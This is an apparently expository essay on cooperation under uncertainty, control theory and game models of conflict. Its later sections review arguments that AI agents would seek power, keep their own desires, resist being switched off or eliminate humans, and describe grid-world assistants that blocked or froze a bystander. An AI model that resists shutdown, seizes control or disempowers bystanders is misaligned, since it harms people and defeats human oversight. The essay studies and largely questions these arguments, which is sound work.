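Groups in that model can't move. Inaba and Akiyama let agents migrate in *Evolution of cooperation among migrating resource-oriented agents under environmental variability* (2025). Agents live on a grid with one or two rich spots that drift. An agent that has too little for its location may move, and it copies its most successful neighbour. In stable surroundings, defectors settled around the rich spots and stayed. When the spots drifted, these settlements broke up and small groups of cooperators formed in their place.

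In the main set of runs, with 1,000 agents, cooperation failed to evolve if agents in need moved less than about 20% of the time, too rarely to keep up with the changing environment. Above that level, a 10% chance per step that a rich spot would move was enough to promote cooperation, and a higher chance added nothing. In populations below about 2,000 whose members rarely moved, cooperation did better without any variability, because constant change also broke up groups of cooperators. The benefit of variability was also much less visible when half or all of the agents started as cooperators.

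*Environmental stochasticity, resource heterogeneity, and the evolution of cooperation* (Lynch, 2025) reports another simulation, in which unpredictable rainfall selected for cooperation only when resources were also patchy and far apart. Non-cooperators used up nearby resources and often died on the way to the next patch, while cooperators stored and shared enough to survive long droughts. Cooperation benefits here because moving is difficult, whereas in Inaba and Akiyama's grid it needs movement. The two results are compatible, because moving puts Lynch's non-cooperators in danger but lets Inaba and Akiyama's cooperators get away from defectors. However, Lynch's cooperators both store and share, so their success can't be credited to sharing alone, and agents that stored without sharing might have done just as well.

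### Noise that works through harshness

In *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, Kim, Son and Park (2026) put cooperators and defectors on a line of sites. Cooperators reduce their own payoff to help each neighbour, and an individual's chance of dying depends on its payoff and the quality of its site. Kim and colleagues compared noise that changes at every site and every step with noise that makes some sites permanently better than others. Changing noise enlarged both the range of conditions in which cooperators dominated and the range in which the whole population died out. Permanent differences hardly moved the boundary between cooperation and defection.

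The changing noise leaves a site's average quality almost unchanged but raises the average death rate, because a drop in quality lowers survival more than an equal rise increases it. By Kim and colleagues' approximation, an individual with no payoff in an environment of average quality 0.9 has a 53% chance of dying each time its turn comes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises that to about 56%. Deaths leave empty sites that separate cooperators from defectors, and clusters of cooperators grow back into these gaps faster than defectors do.

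So in this model, making the environment more variable lowers average survival even when average conditions stay the same. Part of the apparent effect of unpredictability is therefore an effect of harshness, which a researcher who measured only rainfall or temperature would miss. Kim and colleagues calculate cooperation only from runs that didn't end in extinction, and Andras and colleagues likewise use only surviving populations. Field biologists would face the same limitation, since they can't count populations that noise has wiped out.

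### Noise in a shared resource

Cooperation can also change the environment. In *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, Chen, Guan and Wu (2026) model a resource that cooperators restore and defectors deplete. When the resource is plentiful, the players face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When it is exhausted, the payoffs swap and cooperating yields more than defecting. Without noise, the population cycles endlessly. Defectors multiply when the resource is plentiful and run it down, cooperators then take over and restore it, and defectors return.

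Chen and colleagues then let the amount of the resource that players can obtain vary randomly around the amount that exists. When they add the extra term from Wang and colleagues' equation, the cycles die away. In a variant where mutual defection has a payoff of 2 in good times, the cycles without noise grow until the population swings between near-total cooperation and near-total defection. If cooperators restore the resource as fast as defectors deplete it, and *s* is 0.1, noise with a standard deviation above about 0.68 brings the population to a steady mixture. That is a lot of noise for a resource that ranges from 0 to 1, and the model allows the obtainable amount to be negative or to exceed the amount that exists.

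The level of cooperation at which the population settles depends only on how fast cooperators restore the resource compared with how fast defectors deplete it, so noise doesn't raise it. If the two rates are equal, half the players cooperate. But noise does protect against the deep troughs, which could matter more to a fishery than a higher average would.

### Mistakes between partners

So far, players have used the same strategy with everyone and remembered nothing of what a partner did. Partners who meet repeatedly can respond to each other, but they also face another kind of unpredictability. A partner who means to cooperate may fail to because he is ill or a message is lost, and the other sees only that he didn't help.

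*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) describes simple strategies by their chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who use it and never make mistakes each earn 3 per round.

If one player defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, while the first returns to cooperation. They then keep alternating, with one getting 5 and the other 0 each round, so each averages 2.5. Another mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both defecting and earning 1 until a further mistake. Mistakes move the pair between the four possible outcomes without favouring any of them, so in the long run each outcome occurs a quarter of the time and the average payoff is (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4, or 2.25. This long-run average is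 the same however rare mistakes are, but it takes longer to reach when they are rarer.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat still cooperates after cooperation but forgives some defections. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner but makes deliberate cheating more attractive. Suppose a player forgives a fraction *q* of defections, and the partner considers defecting once, then cooperating again. The partner first gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, in which case the partner loses 3. The partner gains nothing on average from cheating as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most one third.

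A partner who always defects would earn 5 when the player forgives and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4*q* on average. This is no more than the 3 earned by cooperating if *q* is at most one half. The limit on occasional cheating is stricter, so the player should forgive about one defection in three. At that rate, a mistake leads to two further defections on average before the pair returns to cooperation.

Another strategy that recovers from mistakes is win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. It earns 5, so it defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

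The table compares the three strategies. Its middle column assumes that 1% of moves go wrong, and the other two assume no mistakes.

| Strategy | Average with a partner who uses it too | Average against a constant defector | What the constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one in three | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |

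Both repairs recover nearly all of the loss between well-meaning partners, but they also let a partner who isn't well-meaning exploit them. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with a constant defector every second round. At these payoffs the defector averages 3 per round, the same as each of two faultless cooperators, so any increase in the defector's payoff would make defection more profitable than cooperation. The right response to a missed payment depends on what share of missed payments are accidents.

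Other partners are unpredictable because they move at random, whatever the other player does. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 1.5 a round on average and defecting earns 3. Neither forgiveness nor retaliation changes what such a partner does next. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to cooperate more only if it obscures the behaviour of a partner who responds to the other player's moves. Otherwise, it is a reason to cooperate less.

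### Axelrod's tournament with noise

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which submitted computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat won both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code of the second tournament's 63 entries and reran the tournament 25,000 times, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and matches of 63 to 308 moves. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so a different program could easily have won the original tournament.

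Knight and colleagues then gave every move a 1% chance of coming out wrong. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated in 61% of moves, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. Programs that cooperated somewhat less than their partners tended to do better, so by this measure noise did not favour the most forgiving players.

That result should be interpreted cautiously because the entrants wrote their programs for a game without mistakes. Many would probably have added ways to recover from them if Axelrod had warned them. Borufsen did so anyway. His program behaves much like tit-for-tat but can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the partner has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the partner looks random or hostile. With 1% noise, it came tenth among the original entries,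 ahead of tit-for-tat.

A much larger field of 272 strategies included many that had been trained by computer. The best of the original programs came 16th without noise, 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5% noise. Some of the elaborate programs of 1980 seem to have had features they had no chance to use in their first tournament. More complicated strategies can limit the damage from mistakes, but overall cooperation was still lower with noise than without it.

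### Whether errors undo the benefit of repetition

A tournament has a fixed list of competitors, but in a population successful strategies displace others, and the survivors then mostly meet one another. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, calculate when cooperation evolves among players who copy their neighbours in a network. A player who helps loses *c*, and the partner gains *b*. On some networks, one-off meetings favour cooperation only if *b* is at least 10 times *c*. For endlessly repeated games without mistakes on such a network, their formula gives a threshold of 3.4 times *c* if players respond to the partner's last move by a fixed rule, and about 1.9 times *c* if they also take account of their own last move.

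For players who follow fixed rules based only on the partner's last move, any error rate above zero returns the threshold to 10. Part of the reason is that only four such rules exist: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner or do the opposite. Copying is the only one that rewards cooperation, and errors reduce two copiers to cooperating half the time. Rules that use both players' last moves tolerate a few errors, but when errors are more common, repetition makes cooperation harder to achieve than in one-off meetings. When players can choose their responses probabilistically, as in generous tit-for-tat, the benefit of repetition shrinks gradually as errors increase.

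Sun and colleagues also find that simple rules outperform better-informed ones when errors are common or relationships are short. An unpredictable environment can cause both.

Cooperation did better in Nowak's simulations. In populations of 1,000 or more, with strong selection and a steady supply of new strategies, it took over in every prisoner's dilemma where it was the best joint outcome, even when the helper lost 95% as much as the receiver gained. The winning strategies could correct mistakes. But the usual error rate in these simulations was about 1 in 10,000, and when it approached 1 in 100, the populations fell short of the best outcome in some games.

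The two papers differ in several assumptions. Sun and colleagues assume that payoffs only slightly influence who gets copied and that new strategies are very rare. Both assumptions make it harder for a population to find and keep a forgiving rule. Populations of 100 often failed to do so in Nowak's simulations as well. A small band of foragers may be closer to a population of 100 than to one of thousands, unless it learns its rules from a wider culture.

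### Punishing, leaving and dominating unreliable partners

Most players in these games can respond to an unreliable partner only by withholding cooperation, as Borufsen's program does after its review. Groups in Inaba and Akiyama's circle can drop their partners, but a group does so when it is poor, whether or not its partners have been unreliable.

Nowak describes a model of punishment by Traulsen and colleagues in which players can defect, contribute to a common good, or contribute and also give up some of their payoff to punish those who don't. Most players defect if new strategies appear rarely, but contributors prevail if new ones appear often. Frequent new strategies make other players less predictable, so in this model more uncertainty about them goes with more cooperation. Nowak finds something similar without punishment. When everyone reciprocates, players who cooperate unconditionally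 do just as well and slowly become common, until defectors can exploit them. Variety among players slows this drift if the population is large.

Zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, give one player some power over the other by fixing a linear relation between their scores. Extortionate versions ensure that whenever the partner's score rises, the extortioner's rises more. Knight and colleagues added several zero-determinant strategies, among others, to Axelrod's original field. A generous one won, and the other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking. Those matches had no noise, so they don't show whether domination raises a player's score when moves are sometimes mistaken. An extortioner also needs its partner to keep playing, so it is a poor model of an agent that removes its rivals.

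*Survivor's dilemma* (Kayser and Lampert, 2021) models payoffs as chances of surviving the next threat, and players who live longer leave more offspring. A player who takes help and gives none makes its partner more likely to die, and if the partner does die, the player faces later threats alone. This punishes cheating even though nobody intends to punish. With two players, however, a more volatile environment raises the initial share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread. With three, cooperation can spread under some conditions even if everyone starts by defecting.

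## Control theory and agents that seek control

The players in those games could reward a partner or withhold help, but they couldn't act on the weather or anything else that made their payoffs uncertain. Control theory studies agents that can. Engineers use it to steer machines, and economists use it to advise central banks. Uncertainty can leave an agent's best level of control unchanged, lower it or raise it, depending on what the agent is uncertain about.

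### Uncertain weather and uncertain tools

Suppose a farmer wants to keep a flooded field at a set depth, and the water is *x* centimetres too high. She changes the level by *u*, and the weather then changes it by a random amount that averages zero. She wants to end up near the target without too much work, so she minimises the average of the squared final error plus *u*². That average is (*x* + *u*)² + *u*² plus the variance of the weather's effect. She can't change the variance, so her best action is always *u* = −*x*/2. If the water is 10 cm too high, she lowers it by 5 cm whether the month is calm or stormy. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, because she acts as if she knew the weather would be average.

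The result assumes that her loss rises with the square of the error. If the bank gave way once the water reached a certain height, she would have reason to keep the level lower in stormy months. Certainty equivalence also covers only how hard she should work the gate she already has. The weather's variance still adds to her losses, so she would get rid of it if she could. If half the variance came from a neighbour who drew water from the same channel without warning, a reliable agreement about when he draws it could remove as much variance as taking over his gate.

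Uncertainty about the gate itself has a different effect. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) considered a policymaker who doesn't know exactly how strongly an action will work. Suppose the economy is *y* away from its target, and each unit of action closes the gap by an amount with average *a* and variance *v*. An action of size *u* then gives an average squared error of (*y* − *au*)² + *vu*², plus the variance of any outside noise. The best action is *ay*/(*a*² + *v*). When *a* = 1, this closes the whole gap if *v* = 0, but the best action is half as large if *v* = 1.

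When an action's effect is uncertain, a larger action creates more variance. Barlevy (2010) explains in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* that the policymaker therefore accepts missing the target on average in return for a steadier result. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* finds that gradual adjustment is best when the problem continues over many periods. By the same reasoning, a ruler who can't tell how strongly a village will react to threats has grounds to threaten it less.

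Uncertainty about how a problem will develop can justify more control. Suppose an error persists from one step to the next unless the agent corrects it, and the agent's loss at each step is the squared error plus the squared correction. Under the formulas in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (Ku, Athans and Varaiya, 1977), the agent should correct 62% of the error at each step. If the error is instead multiplied at each step by a random factor with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5, the agent should correct 78%, because an uncorrected error of 1 now has an average square of 1.5 one step later and so adds more to the loss. *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies* (Shupp, 1976) also found that doubt about how the economy carries over from one period to the next strengthens the best policy, while doubt about the policy's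 effect weakens it and outside noise leaves it unchanged.

### Planning for the worst

These calculations require probabilities, but an agent without them can choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Barlevy illustrates this with a puzzle that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker walks one mile straight into a forest from a long, straight road, takes a nap and forgets which way he came. If he walks a mile in any direction and then follows a circle centred on the spot where he napped, he will reach the road within 7.28 miles. A better path guarantees that he will reach it within about 6.40 miles. He can choose that path without knowing how likely the road is to lie in any direction.

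Engineers often treat worst-case planning as a game. Suppose that, instead of random weather, an opponent watches the farmer act and then pushes the water by *w* to hurt her, incurring a penalty of *t* × *w*². She minimises (*x* + *u* + *w*)² + *u*² − *t* × *w*². If *t* is above 1, his best push is (*x* + *u*)/(*t* − 1). Her loss is then (*x* + *u*)² × *t*/(*t* − 1) + *u*², which is lowest when she cancels a fraction *t*/(2*t* − 1) of the original error.

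The losses below are multiples of *x*². Those against the opponent subtract his cost, and those in ordinary weather leave out the weather's variance.

| Opponent's cost, *t* | Share of the error she cancels | Her loss against him | Her loss against him if she cancels only half | Her loss in ordinary weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 1/2 | – | – | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
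| 1.25 | 5/6 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.72 |

The less the opponent is penalised for pushing, the harder she should work. If *t* is exactly 1, her loss has a limit only if she cancels the error entirely. If *t* is below 1, he gains by pushing without limit whatever she does, so no response can limit her loss.

H-infinity control extends this game to many steps. It limits the damage from any sequence of disturbances in proportion to their total size. In the one-step game with *t* = 2, for example, the farmer's rule keeps her loss to at most (2/3)*x*² + 2*w*², however the water moves.

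The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied the same idea to people who fear their model of the economy is wrong. An imaginary opponent replaces the model with one that is worse for them, and incurs a penalty that rises with the entropy distance between the two models, a statistical measure of how much their predictions differ. If the noise is normally distributed with variance *v*, shifting its average by *w* gives an entropy distance of *w*²/(2*v*), so the penalty has the same form as *t* × *w*². Barlevy suggests setting the penalty so that the agent worries only about models that past data can't easily rule out.

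The obvious objection is that weather, unlike an opponent, doesn't respond to the farmer's choices in whatever way harms her most. If she prepares for an opponent with *t* = 1.25 and faces only ordinary weather, the part of her loss that she can influence is 44% higher than it needs to be. Barlevy cites a related criticism from the economist Lars Svensson, who warned that very unlikely models can determine the policy. Barlevy replies that someone who has no probabilities can't call the worst case unlikely, and that the choice of rule is then a matter of taste. That is a fair defence of the lost hiker, but a farmer with twenty years of rainfall records has some idea of the probabilities.

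The objection is weaker if the uncertainty comes from a rival who can see the farmer's choice and gains from her loss. Few real rivals fit the model exactly, though. A neighbour who takes water usually wants the water, not her ruin, so he might accept a trade. The farmer in this game also can't act against the rival himself, for example by attacking him first.

Planning for the worst doesn't always call for stronger action, either. Barlevy applies it to Brainard's problem, assuming that the policymaker knows only the range in which the action's effect must lie. If the range is entirely positive, the best action is *y* divided by the range's midpoint. If the action might have the opposite of its intended effect, the best choice is to do nothing. A tiny change in the range can therefore change the best policy from acting to doing nothing. With a range of 0.01 to 2, the policymaker should act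 almost as strongly as if the effect were known to be 1, but with a range of −0.01 to 2, not at all. In these examples, planning for the worst leads to more control when the fear is about what the world will do, but to less when it is about the effect of one's own action.

### When no amount of effort is enough

Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977) showed in *The uncertainty threshold principle* that above a certain level of uncertainty, even the best possible rule of this kind can't keep a growing problem in check. Suppose an error grows 1.2-fold at each step if left alone. The agent applies a correction of *g* times the error, and each unit of correction has a random effect *b* with an average of 1 and a variance of *v*. The next error is (1.2 − *gb*) times the last, so its square is multiplied on average by 1.44 − 2.4*g* + (1 + *v*)*g*².

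This factor is lowest when *g* = 1.2/(1 + *v*), where it equals 1.44*v*/(1 + *v*). The average squared error shrinks only if the factor is below 1, which requires *v* to be less than 1/0.44, or about 2.27.

| Variance of the effect, *v* | Best correction, *g* | Change in average squared error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | × 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | × 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.40 | × 0.96 |
| 2.27 | 0.37 | × 1.00 |
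| 3 | 0.30 | × 1.08 |

Control becomes much less useful well before *v* reaches its limit of 2.27. If outside noise adds a variance of 1 at every step, the average squared error settles at about 3.6 when *v* is 1 and at 25 when *v* is 2. Above the limit, no linear rule keeps the error bounded, because stronger corrections add too much variance and weaker ones let the error grow.

The limit is 1/(*A*² − 1) for an error that grows *A*-fold per step. It is about 4.8 for 10% growth and 0.8 for 50% growth, so faster-growing errors require more reliable tools. There is no such limit for an error that doesn't grow.

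The limit applies to an average, which a few extreme runs can dominate, as with the bets that made gamblers rich on average but left the median gambler poor. If the effects are normally distributed with a variance of 3, a typical run still shrinks under the best rule. The derivation also assumes that the effect is drawn afresh at each step, so the agent can't learn it. If the effect is fixed but unknown, the agent can learn about it from experience. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, published by the Bank of England, makes the related point that a large data set can reduce doubt about an economic model's parameters while conditions remain stable.

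Ku and colleagues show that an agent who discounts future losses may still have a best plan when *v* is above the limit. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, a best plan exists until *v* reaches about 3.4. When *v* is between 2.27 and 3.4, the agent's best plan minimises its discounted losses, but the average squared error still grows without bound.

Partners can raise the limit. If two agents each supply half the correction and their effects are independent, combining them halves the variance, so each agent's variance can be as high as 4.5. One agent who controlled both tools would get the same benefit, as with pooled herds.

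### Requisite variety

An agent also needs enough different responses to control an outcome. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out this limit in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. For example, an agent might face eight kinds of disturbance with only two possible responses, where a given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Even with the best choices, at least four outcomes remain possible (8/2). The agent would need at least eight responses to hold the outcome constant.

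The agent can therefore gain control by finding more responses or by facing fewer disturbances. A reliable partner with two responses of his own gives the pair four combinations, which can reduce the possible outcomes to two. Removing a neighbour who causes four of the eight disturbances has the same effect. But if the partner also behaves in two ways that the agent can't foresee, the number of disturbances doubles to 16, and the pair again faces at least four possible outcomes. The law covers only the number of possibilities, not how much harm each outcome does or what the agent would lose by removing anyone.

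### Agents that value control for itself

In all these models, control is a means of reaching some target, such as a water level. Some researchers in artificial intelligence instead build agents that treat control as a goal. They often measure it as empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will later observe. If the agent can choose between two actions that reliably lead to two different results, its empowerment is 1 bit.

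Noise reduces empowerment. If noise swaps the results of two actions with probability *p*, empowerment is 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0.53 bits when *p* is 10% or 90%, and zero when *p* is 50%, because the choice of action then makes no difference to the result. The agent can use a tool, or a neighbour, that nearly always does the opposite of what the agent asks, but not one that responds at random.

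An agent that values empowerment therefore has a reason to make others predictable, though not necessarily to overpower them. Suppose two people stand at opposite ends of a staircase, each with a switch for the same light. If both decide at the same moment and one flips her switch at random half the time, the other has no influence over whether the light ends up on. He could tape over her switch, which would give him 1 bit of empowerment and leave her with none. But if she acts first and he can see the light before he decides, he also has 1 bit, so he doesn't need to stop her from acting.

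### Sharing a space with an empowered agent

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that machines should help people by increasing their empowerment, which doesn't require guessing what they want. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how such help affects anyone else nearby.

 

The researchers built grid worlds of 25 squares containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then measured how much influence the bystander's actions had over the next three steps, compared with the same world under an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than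 the random one did, over 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way with boxes or stood on the square it was trying to reach, though none had the goal of harming it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did not help the user.

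Freezing is the closest of these to removing another actor. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander because they treated its movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowerment assistants already assumed that the bystander would move at random when they calculated what the user could do, so they had less reason to stop it. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't vary how predictable the bystander was. If it is right, expecting interference made assistants less likely to control the bystander, and the goal-inferring assistants, which had the narrower goal, did more harm than the assistants that valued the user's control for its own sake.

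The assistants also improved when the researchers trained them to empower both the user and the bystander. In 106 layouts where an empowerment assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, an assistant trained on the sum of the two people's empowerment increased that influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The bystanders also never learned to avoid the assistant or retaliate, as real neighbours would.

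### Minimising surprise

Other learning agents try to make what they observe as predictable as possible. The surprise of an event is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave it, so an event given a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise and one given 1/8 carries 3 bits. If a neighbour visits on half of all days and the agent can't predict which, its average surprise is 1 bit a day. The agent can reduce this to zero by blocking the path or moving out of sight. It can also learn the pattern of the visits if there is one, or agree on a timetable with the neighbour if there isn't.

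Whether such an agent would share risk depends on how it represents the world. A harvest that is equally likely to be 5 or 15 sacks has an average surprise of 1 bit. If two households pool independent harvests and split them equally, each receives 5, 10 or 15 sacks, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average surprise rises to 1.5 bits. An agent that treats each amount as a separate event would therefore avoid the pool. An agent that fits a bell curve to its harvests would join, because halving the variance lowers its average surprise by half a bit.

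Surprise-minimising and empowered agents both do worse with random neighbours, but only a surprise-minimising agent would meet its objective in an empty, unchanging room. An empowered agent needs several outcomes to choose from, so it benefits more from a neighbour who responds to it.

### Agents with randomly drawn desires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument for why agents would seek control. He argues that almost any goal would give a very intelligent machine reason to protect itself, gather resources and eliminate threats. Gallow tests this claim in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining a perfectly rational machine with random desires. The value it assigns to each possible outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, and it picks the action with the highest expected value.

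With only two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one, however predictable its results. With three or more, and values drawn from a normal distribution, the machine is more likely to choose actions with more predictable results. The expected value of an action with many possible outcomes is an average of many random values, so it is usually close to the distribution's mean. An action with one certain outcome depends on a single value, which is more often very high or very low, so the action is more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst.

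Suppose the first of three actions has one guaranteed outcome and the other two each have four equally likely outcomes. The standard deviation of an action's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for the first action and 0.5 for the others. The machine then picks the first action about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. However many equally likely outcomes the other two had, the first action would be best no more than half the time.

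So the machine doesn't dislike uncertainty, and its lean toward the certain action is modest. The lean also depends on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, whereas someone who would enjoy a harvest of 14 sacks would probably enjoy one of 15. If the values of the four outcomes within each uncertain action have a correlation of 0.8, the certain action's share falls from 40% to about 34%.

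Gallow also finds that the machine will often keep its current desires, because an agent with different desires would choose less well by its present standards. It also tends to prefer actions that leave it more choices later. If it must either take today's prize or wait and choose from four others, it waits unless today's is the best of the five, so it waits 80% of the time. This preference can conflict with self-preservation. In one of Gallow's examples, the machine leans towards playing Russian roulette, because surviving each round leads to another choice, while the safe option ends the game.

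### Whether the argument reaches removing others

Gallow doubts that any of these tendencies makes the machine likely to eliminate humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but the result of trying to eliminate them would depend on how they responded. Suppose that leaving a rival alone has two equally likely outcomes, while an attack has one certain outcome if it succeeds and four equally likely ones if it fails. By Gallow's measure, the attack leaves less to chance only if its probability of success is above about 69%. Removing other agents may also reduce the number of choices the machine faces later, because their presence creates decisions for it to make.

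Tarsney (2025) replies in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power does attract agents with random desires, at least in a limited sense. He defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and may accept some risk to get it.

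Most real choices involve giving up one kind of power for another, so the better choice depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest does better in the first position, where its chance of a good result is 100% instead of 83%. If the agent wants only one outcome, it does better in the second, where its chance is 50% instead of 33%. A general ranking of power, which ignores the agent's desires, therefore cannot predict both choices.

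Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome helps satisfy almost any desire. That fits the attack example, where only an agent confident of winning reduces what it leaves to chance. But more power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. If friends ordering pizza would each go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the order. Their power conflicts only when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

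Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if agents do tend to seek power, we can infer little from this about how far they would go to get it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, keeping more options open is at least as likely to be best. Turner and colleagues infer that machines would tend to resist being switched off, since that leaves only one state. Thorstad replaces that single state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected, harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the machine can never leave. The same reasoning then implies that most machines would choose to enter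 Dreamland. If a sensible machine would see that all those states are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

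## Game models of pre-emptive attack and broken agreements

Even an agent that doesn't want power may attack a rival whose next move it can't predict. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Schelling wrote that business partners who could each run off with the firm's money have the same problem.

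### When striking first pays

Suppose two herders share a pasture worth 1, and each gets 0.5 if they stay at peace. Each loses *c* in a fight. If one strikes while the other waits, the attacker also takes *f* from the victim. Each entry is the payoff to the herder choosing the row.

| | Other waits | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.5 | 0.5 − *f* − *c* |
| **Strike** | 0.5 + *f* − *c* | 0.5 − *c* |

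If the other herder strikes, striking at the same moment avoids a loss of *f*. If the other waits, striking gains *f* but loses *c*, because it starts a fight that would not otherwise have happened. Let *q* be the chance that the other strikes. Striking is better than waiting when *f* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than 1 − *f*/*c*.

| First-strike advantage, *f* | Cost of war, *c* | Striking pays if the other's chance of striking is above |
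|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.08 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | (always pays) |

A herder who thinks there is a 30% chance that his neighbour will attack should wait in the first case and strike in the second, though he is equally unsure of his neighbour in both. The level of unpredictability that leads to war therefore depends on the first-strike advantage and the cost of war. If *f* is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each herder strikes even if he is certain that the other will wait.

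### How fear spreads

Schelling found that a small risk of attack need not grow as each side reacts to the other's fear. In his model, this fear either adds nothing to the risk or leads both sides to attack. Suppose two herders both know that each has a 10% chance of striking by accident or in a rage, and that each would strike on purpose only if the other's chance of striking were above 20%. Each can work out that the other has no reason to strike on purpose, so the risk stays at 10%. If one herder's chance rises to 25%, the other strikes to forestall him, and the first, foreseeing this, strikes too.

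False alarms can make fear grow step by step. A state that fears attack may tell its radar crews to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to start a war by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5% plus half of the other's chance. Both settle at 10%. If the fraction is four fifths instead of half, both settle at 25%. That would be enough to justify a deliberate attack if the threshold were 20%. Schelling calculated that two rivals equally likely to attack on purpose, and required to use identical warning systems, would do best with no warning system, provided that surprise wasn't too valuable.

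Doubt about what the other side wants can also spread fear. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011), attacking has a cost that differs between leaders and that rivals can't observe. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A leader gains 0.1 by attacking a peaceful rival and loses 0.8 by staying peaceful when the rival attacks. The 10% of leaders with costs below 0.1 attack whatever they expect their rival to do. The risk of facing one of them leads those with costs of up to 0.17 to attack too. Now 17% of leaders attack, which leads those with costs of up to 0.22 to attack, and so on until a third of leaders attack.

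| Loss from staying peaceful when the rival attacks | Leaders who attack |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 1 or more | 100% |

In all four rows, only 10% of leaders want a war. If the loss is larger than every leader's cost of attacking, the chain continues until everyone attacks, even if far fewer than 10% want a war.

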